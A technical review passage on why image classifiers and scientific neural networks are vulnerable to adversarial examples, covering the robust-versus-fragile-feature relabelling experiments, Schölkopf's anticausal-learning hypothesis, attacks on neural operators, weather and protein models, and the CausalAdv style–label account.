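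Wallace's photographs also contain useful evidence that the fixed-target images lack. For example, the horse labelled "frog" is standing on something green. In the fixed-target images, the unaltered content is evidence for the wrong class, so the network can only have learned the true classes from the perturbations.

### Fragile patterns as parts of visible ones

Ilyas and colleagues treated robust and non-robust features as separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of patterns that people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the object's appearance.

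Researchers tested whether fragile patterns are quirks of the dataset, separate from robust patterns. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, with either random or fixed targets, so that the networks would learn mainly from fragile patterns. They then tested the networks on photographs that had been filtered through an adversarially trained network and so should contain only robust patterns. If the two kinds of pattern were separate, the networks should do no better than chance on these photographs.

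On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on test images filtered through networks of four levels of robustness. The fixed-target network, whose score leakage can only lower, scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. This is only slightly above chance, but the visible patterns in its training images should have pushed it below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-target network scored higher, between 21.8% and 24.4%. Springer and colleagues give chance as 11.1%, which assumes that the classes are equally common. They took the nine classes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose version of the dataset consists mostly of dogs, so the ImageNet margin may be less reliable than it looks.

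If a robust pattern has many predictive parts, two ordinary networks can learn different subsets of them and be equally accurate. That would limit how well perturbations transfer between the networks, and slightly robust networks should share more of the parts they learn. An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images filtered through another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those filtered through a network trained to resist ℓ2 changes of 1/16. Attacks meant to make other networks give a chosen wrong answer mostly failed when built on an ordinary network, and worked much better when built on a slightly robust one.

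The choice of target networks may explain why that seems to contradict Nakkiran's 82.5% transfer rate. Nakkiran's source network was ordinary and the budgets were similar (2.5 in ℓ2, against 2 for Springer and colleagues), but Nakkiran attacked new copies of the same architecture, while Springer and colleagues attacked different architectures. Copies of one architecture may tend to learn the same parts of a pattern.

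### Whether other training methods can use them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that predicting a label is too weak a test. A network can learn to associate a meaningless mark with a class if someone plants the mark in the training images. Li and colleagues propose that a real feature should be useful under many training methods, including self-supervised ones, which use no labels. They tested three:

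- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which trains a network to remove added noise.

They followed the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make two sets of training images, one with an adversarially trained network and the other, the fragile set, with an ordinary network. Each image in the fragile set is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of a randomly chosen photograph. They trained networks with self-supervision, then froze each one and trained a linear readout on the same images with labels. The table gives the accuracy as a percentage of what each method achieved with the original photographs. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet.

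| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, fragile | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Masked image modelling | 89.6% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 13.4% |
| Diffusion | 83.1% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Fragile patterns were nearly as useful as whole photographs for supervised training on CIFAR-10, but much less useful for the other training methods. Li and colleagues call these patterns shortcuts that work only for a particular training method.

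They also built fragile images from the self-supervised networks. Images from the contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised training, where chance is 10%. The pattern was weaker for masked image modelling, whose images gave 22.2% under the same method and 21.7% under contrastive learning. Similarly, perturbations designed to disrupt contrastive learning lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classifier itself lowered it to 0.8%. But a simpler attack, which pushed the network's activations away from their original values, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation between methods is incomplete.

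This is probably not a fair test of whether a feature is real, because self-supervised training does little to make a network learn faint patterns, however well they predict the label. Contrastive learning discards information that cropping and recolouring change. When a network is trained to fill in missing patches, a pattern that alters each pixel by a fraction of a percent contributes almost nothing to the error. The visible content of the fragile images is also unrelated to their labels, so a method that learns mostly from visible content will give the linear readout little information about the labels, even if the faint pattern predicts them perfectly.

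The results count against a stronger reading of the 2019 paper, in which fragile patterns are as much a part of the image as ears and tails, and people just don't notice them. Only robust patterns remained useful under every method. But Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that correlates with the label on natural images, so a shortcut that works on new photographs still meets their definition.

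Li and colleagues also rechecked the claim that ordinary training on robustified images produces a partly robust network. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, such a network kept 15.2% accuracy under PGD but only 3.4% under AutoAttack. An appendix gives higher ℓ2 figures under AutoAttack, from 8.2% with no random alterations to the training images up to 20.8% with flips, crops and colour changes. The 20.8% figure is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, so their result may hold under a stronger attack, but it depends heavily on how the network is trained. Springer's team used test images from the same kind of filter, and these may not be purely robust either.

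### How a perturbation can carry class information

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how information about a class could get into what looks like noise. They studied two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on $N$ images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. An earlier theorem says that such a network labels an image $z$ by the sign of

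$$B(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\,(x_n\cdot z),$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. Each training image counts towards its own label in proportion to how closely $z$ resembles it.

An attacker who wants the label $t$ moves the image along the gradient of $B$, so the perturbation is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, with images from one class added and images from the other subtracted, so it contains a faint copy of everything the network uses to tell the classes apart.

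Now train a second network on the perturbed images with their assigned labels $t_n$. It labels $z$ by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{B(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's own positive weights. The first term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels, and the second is the original network's decision rule multiplied by a positive number. If the assigned labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel, whereas every perturbation adds to the second. For a test image with $d$ pixel values that slightly resembles all the training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$ and the second is of order $d/\sqrt N$. With enough training images, the second network gives the same answers as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely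 resemble a few training images and hardly resemble the rest.

A network can learn from the perturbations even without being trained on any photographs. Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for perturbations added to random noise, which contains no background objects that could reveal the class. They also show that perturbations of only a few pixels carry class information.

The assumptions are very restrictive. One is that training images are nearly perpendicular, which already fails with about 20 images of pure static at CIFAR-10's size, and photographs resemble one another far more than static does. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki's later proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), avoids this restriction and holds for any distribution of data, provided that the network has two layers and is wide enough.

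The earlier theory also fits the random-target experiment much better than the fixed-target one. With two classes, a fixed target flips every label, so the wrong labels no longer cancel. If all the images have the same length $R$ and the same weight, the perturbations outweigh the flipped labels only when $\varepsilon$ is greater than $R/\sqrt N$, but the theorem's conditions keep $\varepsilon$ below about $0.6R/\sqrt N$. To handle flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues add the assumption that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was supposed to show.

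The theory also doesn't establish whether the information in a perturbation is fragile, a question Kumano and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A weighted sum of training images can contain robust patterns too, so their result for random labels is compatible with the leakage that Goh measured.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, address the separate question of why a network would learn fragile patterns when robust ones are available. They prove that, in a simplified model of image data with both kinds, ordinary gradient descent learns mainly the fragile patterns, while adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust patterns and suppresses the learning of fragile ones.

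### What the relabelling experiment establishes

The fixed-target result is still the best evidence that some perturbations carry information that generalizes to new photographs. Crawford and colleagues replicated it in 2026, and neither leakage nor ordinary distillation explains it. But the second network's accuracy measures how much it can learn from the perturbations, not how much the attack's success depended on useful patterns. An attack could add both a useful pattern and one that exploits a quirk of the first network. The second network would then learn from the useful pattern even if the quirk changed the first network's answer.

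The experiment also doesn't show that all adversarial examples rely on such patterns. At the usual budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the network it targeted 98.6% of the time but had almost no effect on a new network. Removing the fragile patterns that networks share might therefore stop many attacks from transferring but still leave each network vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

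## The explanation from inferring causes from their effects

The relabelling experiments do not explain why networks come to rely on evidence that a tiny edit can reverse. Bernhard Schölkopf and several co-authors have suggested that they do so because classifying an image means inferring a cause from its effect. They argue that such anticausal predictions are less stable than predictions of an effect from its cause.

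### The argument

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, contrasted anticausal prediction with causal prediction, such as working out from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice its genes. For images, the argument runs as follows:

1. The label causes the image. A person who decides to write a 7 makes hand movements that leave a 7 on the page, so the label $y$ is the cause and the image $x$ is the effect.
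2. The mechanism that turns causes into effects, $p(x\mid y)$, is stable and does not depend on how common each cause is. Sevens look the same whether they make up a tenth of all digits or half of them.
3. A classifier learns the reverse link, $p(y\mid x)$, which lacks this guarantee.
4. An attacker searches for images on which the reverse link is unreliable.

Bayes' rule shows why the third step follows from the second:

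$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

The reverse link mixes the mechanism with the class frequencies $p(y)$, so it can change when either of them does.

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, calls the second step the principle of independent causal mechanisms and illustrates it with weather stations. Stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. A rule for predicting temperature from altitude should therefore work in both, while a rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not. Schölkopf describes adversarial examples as "interventions optimized to reveal the non-robustness" of the link from effect to cause. This leads to the hypothesis that adversarial examples should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a network predicts effects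 from causes.

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) give a reason to expect a network that predicts effects from causes to be right about unfamiliar inputs. Natural laws are continuous, so a network that fits many examples of a cause and its effect may have identified the law instead of merely imitating it on the training data. They call this an "intuitive belief" and do not prove it. They see no similar reason for optimism in the anticausal direction, from effect to cause, because even a simple mechanism can have a complicated or unstable inverse. On this view, an adversarial example is a failure to generalize beyond the kind of images the network learned from.

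Research outside the study of attacks gives some support for the asymmetry between the two directions. In anticausal learning, unlabelled images should help a classifier, because $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ both inherit properties from the same mechanism. For example, images may fall into clusters that match the classes. In causal learning, unlabelled inputs should not help. Schölkopf and Janzing's team checked this prediction against results from three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that the results agreed with it. This is evidence that the direction matters for learning from unlabelled data, but it does not show how a trained classifier responds to small edits.

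### Two different instabilities

Calling $p(y\mid x)$ unstable can mean that it changes when the class frequencies change, or that it changes sharply when the image changes. Two small examples show the difference.

Suppose an image is a single pixel that is either 0 or 1, and the mechanism is

$$p(x=1\mid y=1)=0.8,\qquad p(x=1\mid y=0)=0.2.$$

If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

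$$p(y=1\mid x=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8.$$

Now suppose that class 1 becomes rarer and makes up only 10% of cases. The same pixel then gives

$$p(y=1\mid x=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx0.31.$$

The best guess has changed from class 1 to class 0, although the image and the mechanism are the same. A classifier trained at the old frequencies would still output 1 and would usually be wrong.

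In the other example, an image has two pixels and two latent causes, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$x=(s_1,\;0.01\,s_2).$$

The mechanism gives $s_2$ little effect on the second pixel, so recovering $s_2$ means multiplying that pixel by 100. A change of 0.01 in the pixel therefore changes the inferred $s_2$ by 1. An inverse problem is ill-posed if it has no unique solution, or if tiny changes in the data can change the solution enormously. The two-pixel example is a mild case because the inference magnifies errors only a hundredfold.

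Neither instability implies the other. In the two-pixel example, $s_2$ is always 100 times the second pixel, whatever the distribution of its values. In the one-pixel example, an attacker can alter the evidence only by changing the pixel across its whole range, from 0 to 1. In an illustration from the 2012 paper, $x$ is $y$ plus random noise, each spread evenly over a range, and the best estimate of $y$ from $x$ follows a bent line whose shape depends on the distribution of $y$. If $y$ runs from 0 to 1 and the noise from −0.1 to 0.1, the line has a slope of 1 in the middle and 1/2 near the ends. This inverse depends on the distribution but is never steeper than the mechanism.

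An attacker edits one image while the network stays fixed, and the class frequencies play no part. Adversarial examples can therefore arise only if the reverse link, from image to class, changes steeply with the image. The independence of mechanisms implies only that this link may change with the class frequencies, so the argument also depends on the claim that inverses tend to be steep.

Even when the inverse is steep, the label may not be affected. If the label depends only on $s_1$, errors about $s_2$ don't change it. If it depends on the sign of $s_2$, a scene with $s_2=1$ produces a second pixel of 0.01 and a scene with $s_2=-1$ produces −0.01. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.02 can make one image identical to the other, and then neither a person nor a network can tell which scene it came from. But people can usually still recognize the object in an attacked photograph, so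 the image must still contain enough information to identify it. An ill-posed inverse might explain why depth or lighting is hard to recover from a photograph, but errors about the object's class must come from how the network infers it. Either the network depends on fragile evidence or the function it has learned is steeper than necessary.

Kilbertus and colleagues concede part of this. They say that some anticausal problems are as easy as their causal counterparts, and that finding only a digit's label may be easy even though nobody could recover the writer's full brain state. They also use examples from computer science to argue that inversion is hard. For instance, adding up chosen numbers from a list is easy, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can find which numbers add up to a given total. But this difficulty is computational, and an answer that takes a long time to find need not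 be sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Searching for the cause

Kilbertus and colleagues propose to solve the anticausal problem with the forward mechanism. With $g(s)$ again standing for the image that a cause $s$ produces, their procedure for an observed image $x$ is:

1. Pick a candidate cause $s$.
2. Compute the image $g(s)$ that it would produce.
3. If $g(s)$ equals $x$, stop and return the label of $s$. Otherwise, try the next candidate.
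4. If no candidates remain, report that $x$ has no valid cause.

They prove that if $g$ is deterministic, known and defined on a finite set of causes, the search finds a cause for $x$ whenever one exists. For example, a computer could classify a photograph of a cat by rendering a library of 3D objects from every angle until one rendering reproduced the photograph. They state as a corollary that the procedure "cannot be fooled". They argue that a rendered teapot will never look like a cat with faint noise added unless the attacker can exploit imperfections in the renderer.

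Searching through possible causes takes an enormous amount of computation. For BigGAN, the image generator described earlier, trying just ten values for each of its 128 numbers would mean generating $10^{128}$ images per class. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest using an ordinary classifier to propose likely causes and the forward mechanism to check them. If an attack made the classifier propose wrong causes, they would fail the check, so the attack would slow the search without causing a wrong answer.

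### Images with two causes and inexact matches

The proof of the corollary relies on each cause having one label and producing one image, but an image can have more than one possible cause. Schölkopf's 2019 paper gives the example of the Beuchet chair, two separate objects that look like a single chair from one viewpoint. If the library contained both an ordinary chair and this arrangement, the search would return whichever it tried first. Kilbertus and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume a unique solution, as is usual in the theory of inverse problems. The corollary therefore holds only if no image could have come from causes with different labels.

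Requiring an exact match also causes problems. If the library contains only clean scenes, an attacked photograph of a dog matches none of them, and the procedure gives no label. Kilbertus and colleagues consider this correct for a heavily manipulated image. After a small perturbation, however, the picture still shows a dog, so giving no label counts against robust accuracy. Ordinary camera noise would also prevent a match, so the procedure would reject almost every real photograph. Treating the noise as another latent cause lets these photographs match, but a picture of a dog can then also be explained as a plane plus a large amount of noise.

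A practical version would accept the closest rendering. Suppose every natural image lies within a distance $r$ of the rendering of its true cause, and renderings from different classes are at least $D$ apart. After a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, the image is at most $r+\varepsilon$ from the right rendering and at least $D-r-\varepsilon$ from any wrong one. The closest rendering therefore has the right label whenever

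$$\varepsilon<\frac{D}{2}-r.$$

This guarantee is real, but it depends on the gap between the classes and the accuracy of the renderings, not on the direction of causation. Looking up the nearest picture in a dense enough collection of labelled photographs would give the same guarantee. With a flawed renderer, $r$ may be large and $D$ small, in which case the guarantee covers only small perturbations or none.

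Another option is to weigh the causes by probability. Kilbertus and colleagues regard Bayesian inference as a form of their search, because it asks how likely each cause is to produce the observed image. The model with ten thousand weak pixels shows that this can fail even when the mechanism is known exactly. Each pixel there carries a signal of $0.03y$ in noise with a standard deviation of 1, so with equally common classes Bayes' rule gives

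$$\ln\frac{p(y=+1\mid x)}{p(y=-1\mid x)}=0.06\sum_i x_i.$$

For a typical image from the positive class, the pixels add up to 300, so the logarithm of the odds is 18 and the odds for the right class are about 66 million to one. Lowering every pixel by 0.06 changes the sum to −300 and reverses the odds. The model's one strong pixel contributes only about 2.9 to the logarithm. A classifier can thus use the true causal model, make correct inferences from it and still be fooled, because the model does not include the attack. Kilbertus and colleagues cite several defences that replace the true mechanism with a trained image generator, and say that the main difficulties are learning reliable generators and searching efficiently.

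### Whether a feed-forward network could run the search

Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a convolutional classifier cannot carry out the search because it has a fixed number of layers, while the number of candidates to check varies from image to image. A recurrent network, which can apply the same layers repeatedly, could in principle continue until it found a match. They mention one recurrent network that refined its guesses with a known image model and could identify more objects in a scene than it had seen together in training. This suggests better generalization, but it is not a test against attacks.

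For a finite set of causes, the claim that a feed-forward network cannot do this is too strong. A network can compare an image with every candidate at the same time if it has enough units. In ℓ2 distance, the rendering closest to $x$ is the one with the highest value of

$$x\cdot g(s)-\tfrac12\|g(s)\|^2,$$

which a single linear unit can compute for each candidate. One very wide layer followed by a choice of the maximum would be enough. The real obstacle is the number of candidates, and $10^{128}$ units is out of the question.

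A network could also give the same answers without running the search. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that neural networks can approximate complicated inverse functions on data like their training data, and doubt only that the approximation will hold on other data. Their point about fixed computation therefore does not prove that convolutional networks must have adversarial examples. It applies equally to fully connected networks, so it cannot explain any weakness peculiar to convolution. It does suggest how a convolutional network might fail to recover latent causes, since the network answers without checking whether the predicted object could have produced the image.

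### Whether the label is a cause or an effect

The whole argument assumes that labels cause images. Whether they do depends on how someone collected the data, and a set of labelled digits could come about in three ways:

- An experimenter gives a writer a list of digits to write, so the label causes the image.
- A writer decides which digits to write and records each label next to the image, so the writer's intention causes both.
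- A person looks at existing images and labels them, so the image causes the label.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three corresponding views of digit recognition. In its version of the common-cause view, hidden "Nature Variables" affect both the image and the label.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One objects that most image classification is causal, because human annotators produce the labels by looking at the pixels. If several annotators agree on nearly every picture, $p(y\mid x)$ is almost deterministic and should stay the same across datasets. Making one class rarer would not change the label annotators give a particular picture, so the one-pixel example would not apply. The other student replies that some labels do not come from the image, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of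 a biopsy.

If this objection is right, annotated photographs are evidence against Schölkopf's hypothesis. A network trained on them would be predicting an effect (the label) from its cause (the image), so under the hypothesis it should be hard to fool, but ordinary ImageNet classifiers are easy to fool. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) answers the objection by separating the real-world process that produced a picture of a cow from the mental process by which someone later labeled it a cow. Its analysis considers only the real-world process and treats the animal as the cause of the picture.

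That is a reasonable way to describe how pictures arise, but it does not establish why a network is fragile, because training uses only the pairs of images and labels. If all three ways of collecting digits produced the same pairs, the same training run would give the same network, with the same adversarial examples. The causal direction can affect a network's fragility only by affecting which images and labels occur together. A proponent of the theory would therefore have to show that anticausal mechanisms tend to produce data from which networks learn steep functions, and the independence principle alone does not imply this.

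### People infer causes too

On Schölkopf's account, human vision also infers causes from effects, since people see only the light that reaches their eyes and have to work out what objects it came from. But the perturbations that fool networks usually don't change people's answers, so inferring causes from effects cannot by itself cause the weakness.

Kilbertus and colleagues reply that people have internal causal models and use them to check their guesses. They cite research in which merely looking at single letters activated a brain area involved in movement. They also compare a trained classifier to the fast, associative thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and the search to the slower, rule-based System 2. This reply makes the explanation depend on whether the classifier checks its answer rather than on the direction of the task. It also implies that people should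 be easier to fool when they have no time to check.

### Adversarial examples when predicting effects from causes

In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues knew of only one apparent case of adversarial examples outside anticausal tasks, which infer causes from effects. It involved a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and then rebuilds the image. They attributed the failure to the compression step, which also works from effect to cause. Researchers have since attacked several networks that predict effects from causes.

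Attacks on networks that predict physical effects from their causes are harder to interpret than attacks on image classifiers. A faint perturbation to a photo of a dog should not change its label, but a small change to a physical cause should normally change the effect. If the network's prediction changes a lot, the prediction may be wrong, or the physical system may really be that sensitive.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, separates these possibilities. A neural operator is a network that imitates a numerical solver for differential equations, for example by predicting the later state of a fluid from its starting state. Let $F$ be the network, $G$ the solver and $u$ the input. Sun's attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the following error as large as possible:

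$$\|F(u+\delta)-G(u+\delta)\|.$$

The solver receives the altered input too, so a large error means the network no longer follows the physics. In one example with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the attack increased the error measure from 34.82 to 263.9. This is an adversarial example in the causal direction, and the fault lies in the learned approximation. Sun points out that a good neural operator's output has to change whenever the solver's does, so the operator should not simply be insensitive to its input.

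Schölkopf and Janzing's team had already warned in 2012 that even if the mechanism is the same everywhere, learning from a limited number of examples may favour a simple function that fits only where inputs are common. A stable mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned it correctly for the unusual inputs an attacker chooses.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural operators that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger. The networks take 102 inputs, which are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. Their normal error was between 1.3% and 1.5%. When the attacker changed just one input, the error exceeded 20% in 52% to 71% of the test cases, depending on the network. With three changed inputs, the error of the most vulnerable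 network, S-DeepONet, exceeded 40% in 77.7% of cases, while the other three networks never reached that level. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded, so here too the choice of perturbation mattered far more than its size.

The attacker in this study could change only a few inputs, and each had to stay within its normal physical range. A single change could therefore be fairly large, and the true flow might have changed as well. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), however, describes the problem as one where the equations give nearly the same flow for the altered inputs. It attributes the failure to the networks' internal representations, which training optimizes for accurate reconstruction without requiring physically similar inputs to stay close together. This resembles the account in which training never penalizes image classifiers for relying on fragile evidence.

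Weather forecasting is a harder case to judge. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, Google's forecasting network, which predicts later weather from earlier weather. They measured perturbations against the background error, the typical error of the short-range forecast that meteorologists use to estimate the current weather. Perturbations of about 0.08% of that error were enough, on average, to create a false forecast of extreme wind or heat two days ahead. At 0.25%, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 metres per second. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes a similar attack on another type of forecasting network.

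The atmosphere is itself very sensitive to its starting state, and Imgrund and colleagues did not run the altered observations through a physical model. Their largest perturbation was only 1/400 of the error that forecasters normally face, so the real weather would be unlikely to respond so strongly. But that error is mostly random, and a perturbation aimed at the atmosphere's most sensitive directions could have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Scoring the same attack with a physical model, as in Sun's method, would show how much of the change comes from the network.

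Proteins provide a third kind of test, since the sequence of amino acids in a protein largely determines how it folds. In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023) randomly replaced up to five amino acids in each of 111 COVID-19 proteins, using only sequences that counted as similar to the original under standard biological scoring. For each protein, they tried several replacements and kept the one that changed AlphaFold's predicted structure the most. The new predictions were on average about 34% similar to the original ones, on a scale where identical structures score 100%. In *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021), a similar attack on the network RoseTTAFold moved the predicted structure by 0.1 to 34 ångströms, depending on the protein.

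Neither result compares the new predictions with the true structures of the altered proteins. Both rely on the rule that similar sequences usually fold alike. This rule has known exceptions, and an attacker who searches for the largest change may be more likely to find one of them. The task is also not purely causal, because AlphaFold also uses related sequences from nature, and evolution has tended to keep the ones that preserve a working structure. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports the opposite error, in which predictions stay the same under mutations that should physically change the structure.

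Sun's example disproves the claim that adversarial examples are impossible in causal learning. They may still be harder to find there, but none of these studies compared the two directions on the same problem. A fair comparison would be to train one network to predict images from scenes and another to predict scenes from the same images, then attack both with perturbations of comparable size.

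## The explanation from unstable links between style and label

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argue in *CausalAdv* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they learn links between the label and style variables such as background and lighting. This explanation is more specific than the anticausal one, since it attributes the vulnerability to a particular kind of evidence rather than to the direction of the task, which is to infer an object from its image.

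### The content–style graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The core of the graph that Zhang and colleagues draw is

$$S\to X\leftarrow C\to Y,$$

where $C$ is the content (whatever makes the picture a dog), $S$ is the style, $X$ is the natural image and $Y$ is the label. Content and style are independent. The attacker then adds a perturbation that depends on the image, the label and the network's weights.

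Because content and style are independent, style doesn't help predict the label across the whole dataset, but it can once we fix the image. Suppose $c$ and $s$ are independent fair bits, the image is $x=c+s$ and the label is $y=c$. If $x$ is 1, exactly one of the bits is 1, so the label is 1 when the style is 0, and 0 when the style is 1. Style then determines the label without influencing it. Zhang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and argue that a network that learns it will fail when an attacker changes it.

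In this example, however, the dependence is just the subtraction $c=x-s$. A classifier given only $x$ has to guess whenever $x=1$, so it is right 75% of the time. If it were also given the style $s$, it would always be right. Similarly, we tell white paper in shadow from grey paper in sunlight by working out the lighting.

*Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example in which using style protects a classifier. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose the classifier sees a style variable $s$ and a measurement $m=2s+y+\text{noise}$. The best linear predictor of $y$ gives $s$ a weight of −2 times the weight of $m$. If $s$ rises by 1, $m$ rises by 2, and the two effects on the prediction cancel. If the predictor ignored $s$, its prediction would shift. An attacker who edits $m$ alone changes the prediction whether or not the predictor uses $s$.

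Hidden style is a more serious problem, because the classifier's best answer depends on how common each style is. If $s=1$ in 90% of the training images, the best answer at $x=1$ is 0. If the classifier is then used where $s=1$ in only 10% of images, that answer is wrong nine times out of ten. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) uses a graph of the same shape for medical images, with the hospital in place of style. Its method reached 84.4% accuracy on the Camelyon17 dataset, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. The graph seems well suited to failures of this kind, but style frequencies, like class frequencies, are irrelevant when an attacker edits a single image.

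### Comparing natural and attacked images

To connect the graph with attacks, Zhang and colleagues expand the probability of the label given a natural image $X$, and given an attacked image $\tilde X$:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s),\qquad P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X)=\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid\tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X,s).$$

The subscript $\theta$ shows that the attacked images depend on the network under attack. In each sum, the first factor is the probability of a style given the image, and the second links the label to both the image and the style. Zhang and colleagues argue that an invisible perturbation can hardly change the style, so the attack must work mainly through the second factor. They conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely too heavily on correlations between label and style.

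The model with ten thousand weak pixels shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Each pixel there is $x_i=0.03y+n_i$, and the noise $n_i$ is a style variable because it affects the image but not the label. For a given noise value, the label is $(x_i-n_i)/0.03$. After the attacker subtracts $0.06y$ from every pixel, it is $-(x_i-n_i)/0.03$. The second factor has completely reversed, as predicted, even though the classifier relied only on the $0.03y$ term and not on the noise. An attack that changes the image but not the content or style can alter the second factor whatever evidence the network uses, so the comparison cannot show that style is the cause.

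### The CausalAdv training method

The method tries to make the link between style and label the same on natural and attacked images. If $h$ is the classifier and $\delta$ is the perturbation, it minimizes the average of

$$L(h(x+\delta),y)+\gamma L(h(x),y)+\lambda\big[L(g(\hat s(x+\delta)),y)+\beta L(g(\hat s(x)),y)\big],$$

where $\hat s$ is an estimate of the style and $g$ is a second readout that predicts the label from it. With $\lambda=\gamma=0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. Another version builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

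The network gets no labels for background or lighting. Zhang and colleagues treat the class scores as the content, and directions in the network's activations that are uncorrelated with those scores as the style. This "style" is therefore whatever the main readout doesn't use, which could include facts about the object. The extra terms also fit the graph poorly. In the graph, style alone contains no information about the label, but training $g$ to predict the label from the style directions pushes label information into them.

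The table gives accuracy under attack, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Adversarial training | With CausalAdv | TRADES | With CausalAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | PGD, 40 steps | 95.75% | 96.37% | 96.55% | 96.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 51.92% | 54.44% | 53.64% | 54.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 25.15% | 27.62% | 27.91% | 28.57% |
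| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 49.58% | 51.56% | 52.46% | 54.09% |

The PGD rows use the best network saved during training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the version based on ordinary adversarial training gained 2.5 points when we compare these best networks, but 5.4 points when we compare the networks at the end of training. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, and part of the benefit comes from slowing this decline. The same version lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 80.4%.

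*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that a standard checklist for testing robustness calls for adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. Zhang and colleagues tried one by adding their own training loss to the objective of PGD. Accuracy was 51.68%, against 51.82% under ordinary PGD with 20 steps. But running ordinary PGD for 100 steps lowered it to 48.05%. The adaptive attack is a weak test because it does less damage than a longer run of the standard one. The gain of about two points under AutoAttack is better evidence that the method helps, though not that it helps for the reason given.

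### Confounders and instrumental variables

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, attribute adversarial examples to confounders, which are common causes that make two other things correlate. In their example, many vertical edges often occur with the digit 1, so a network learns to count edges instead of recognizing the digit's overall shape. An attacker can then fool the network by adding a few faint edges, which is much easier than redrawing the digit.

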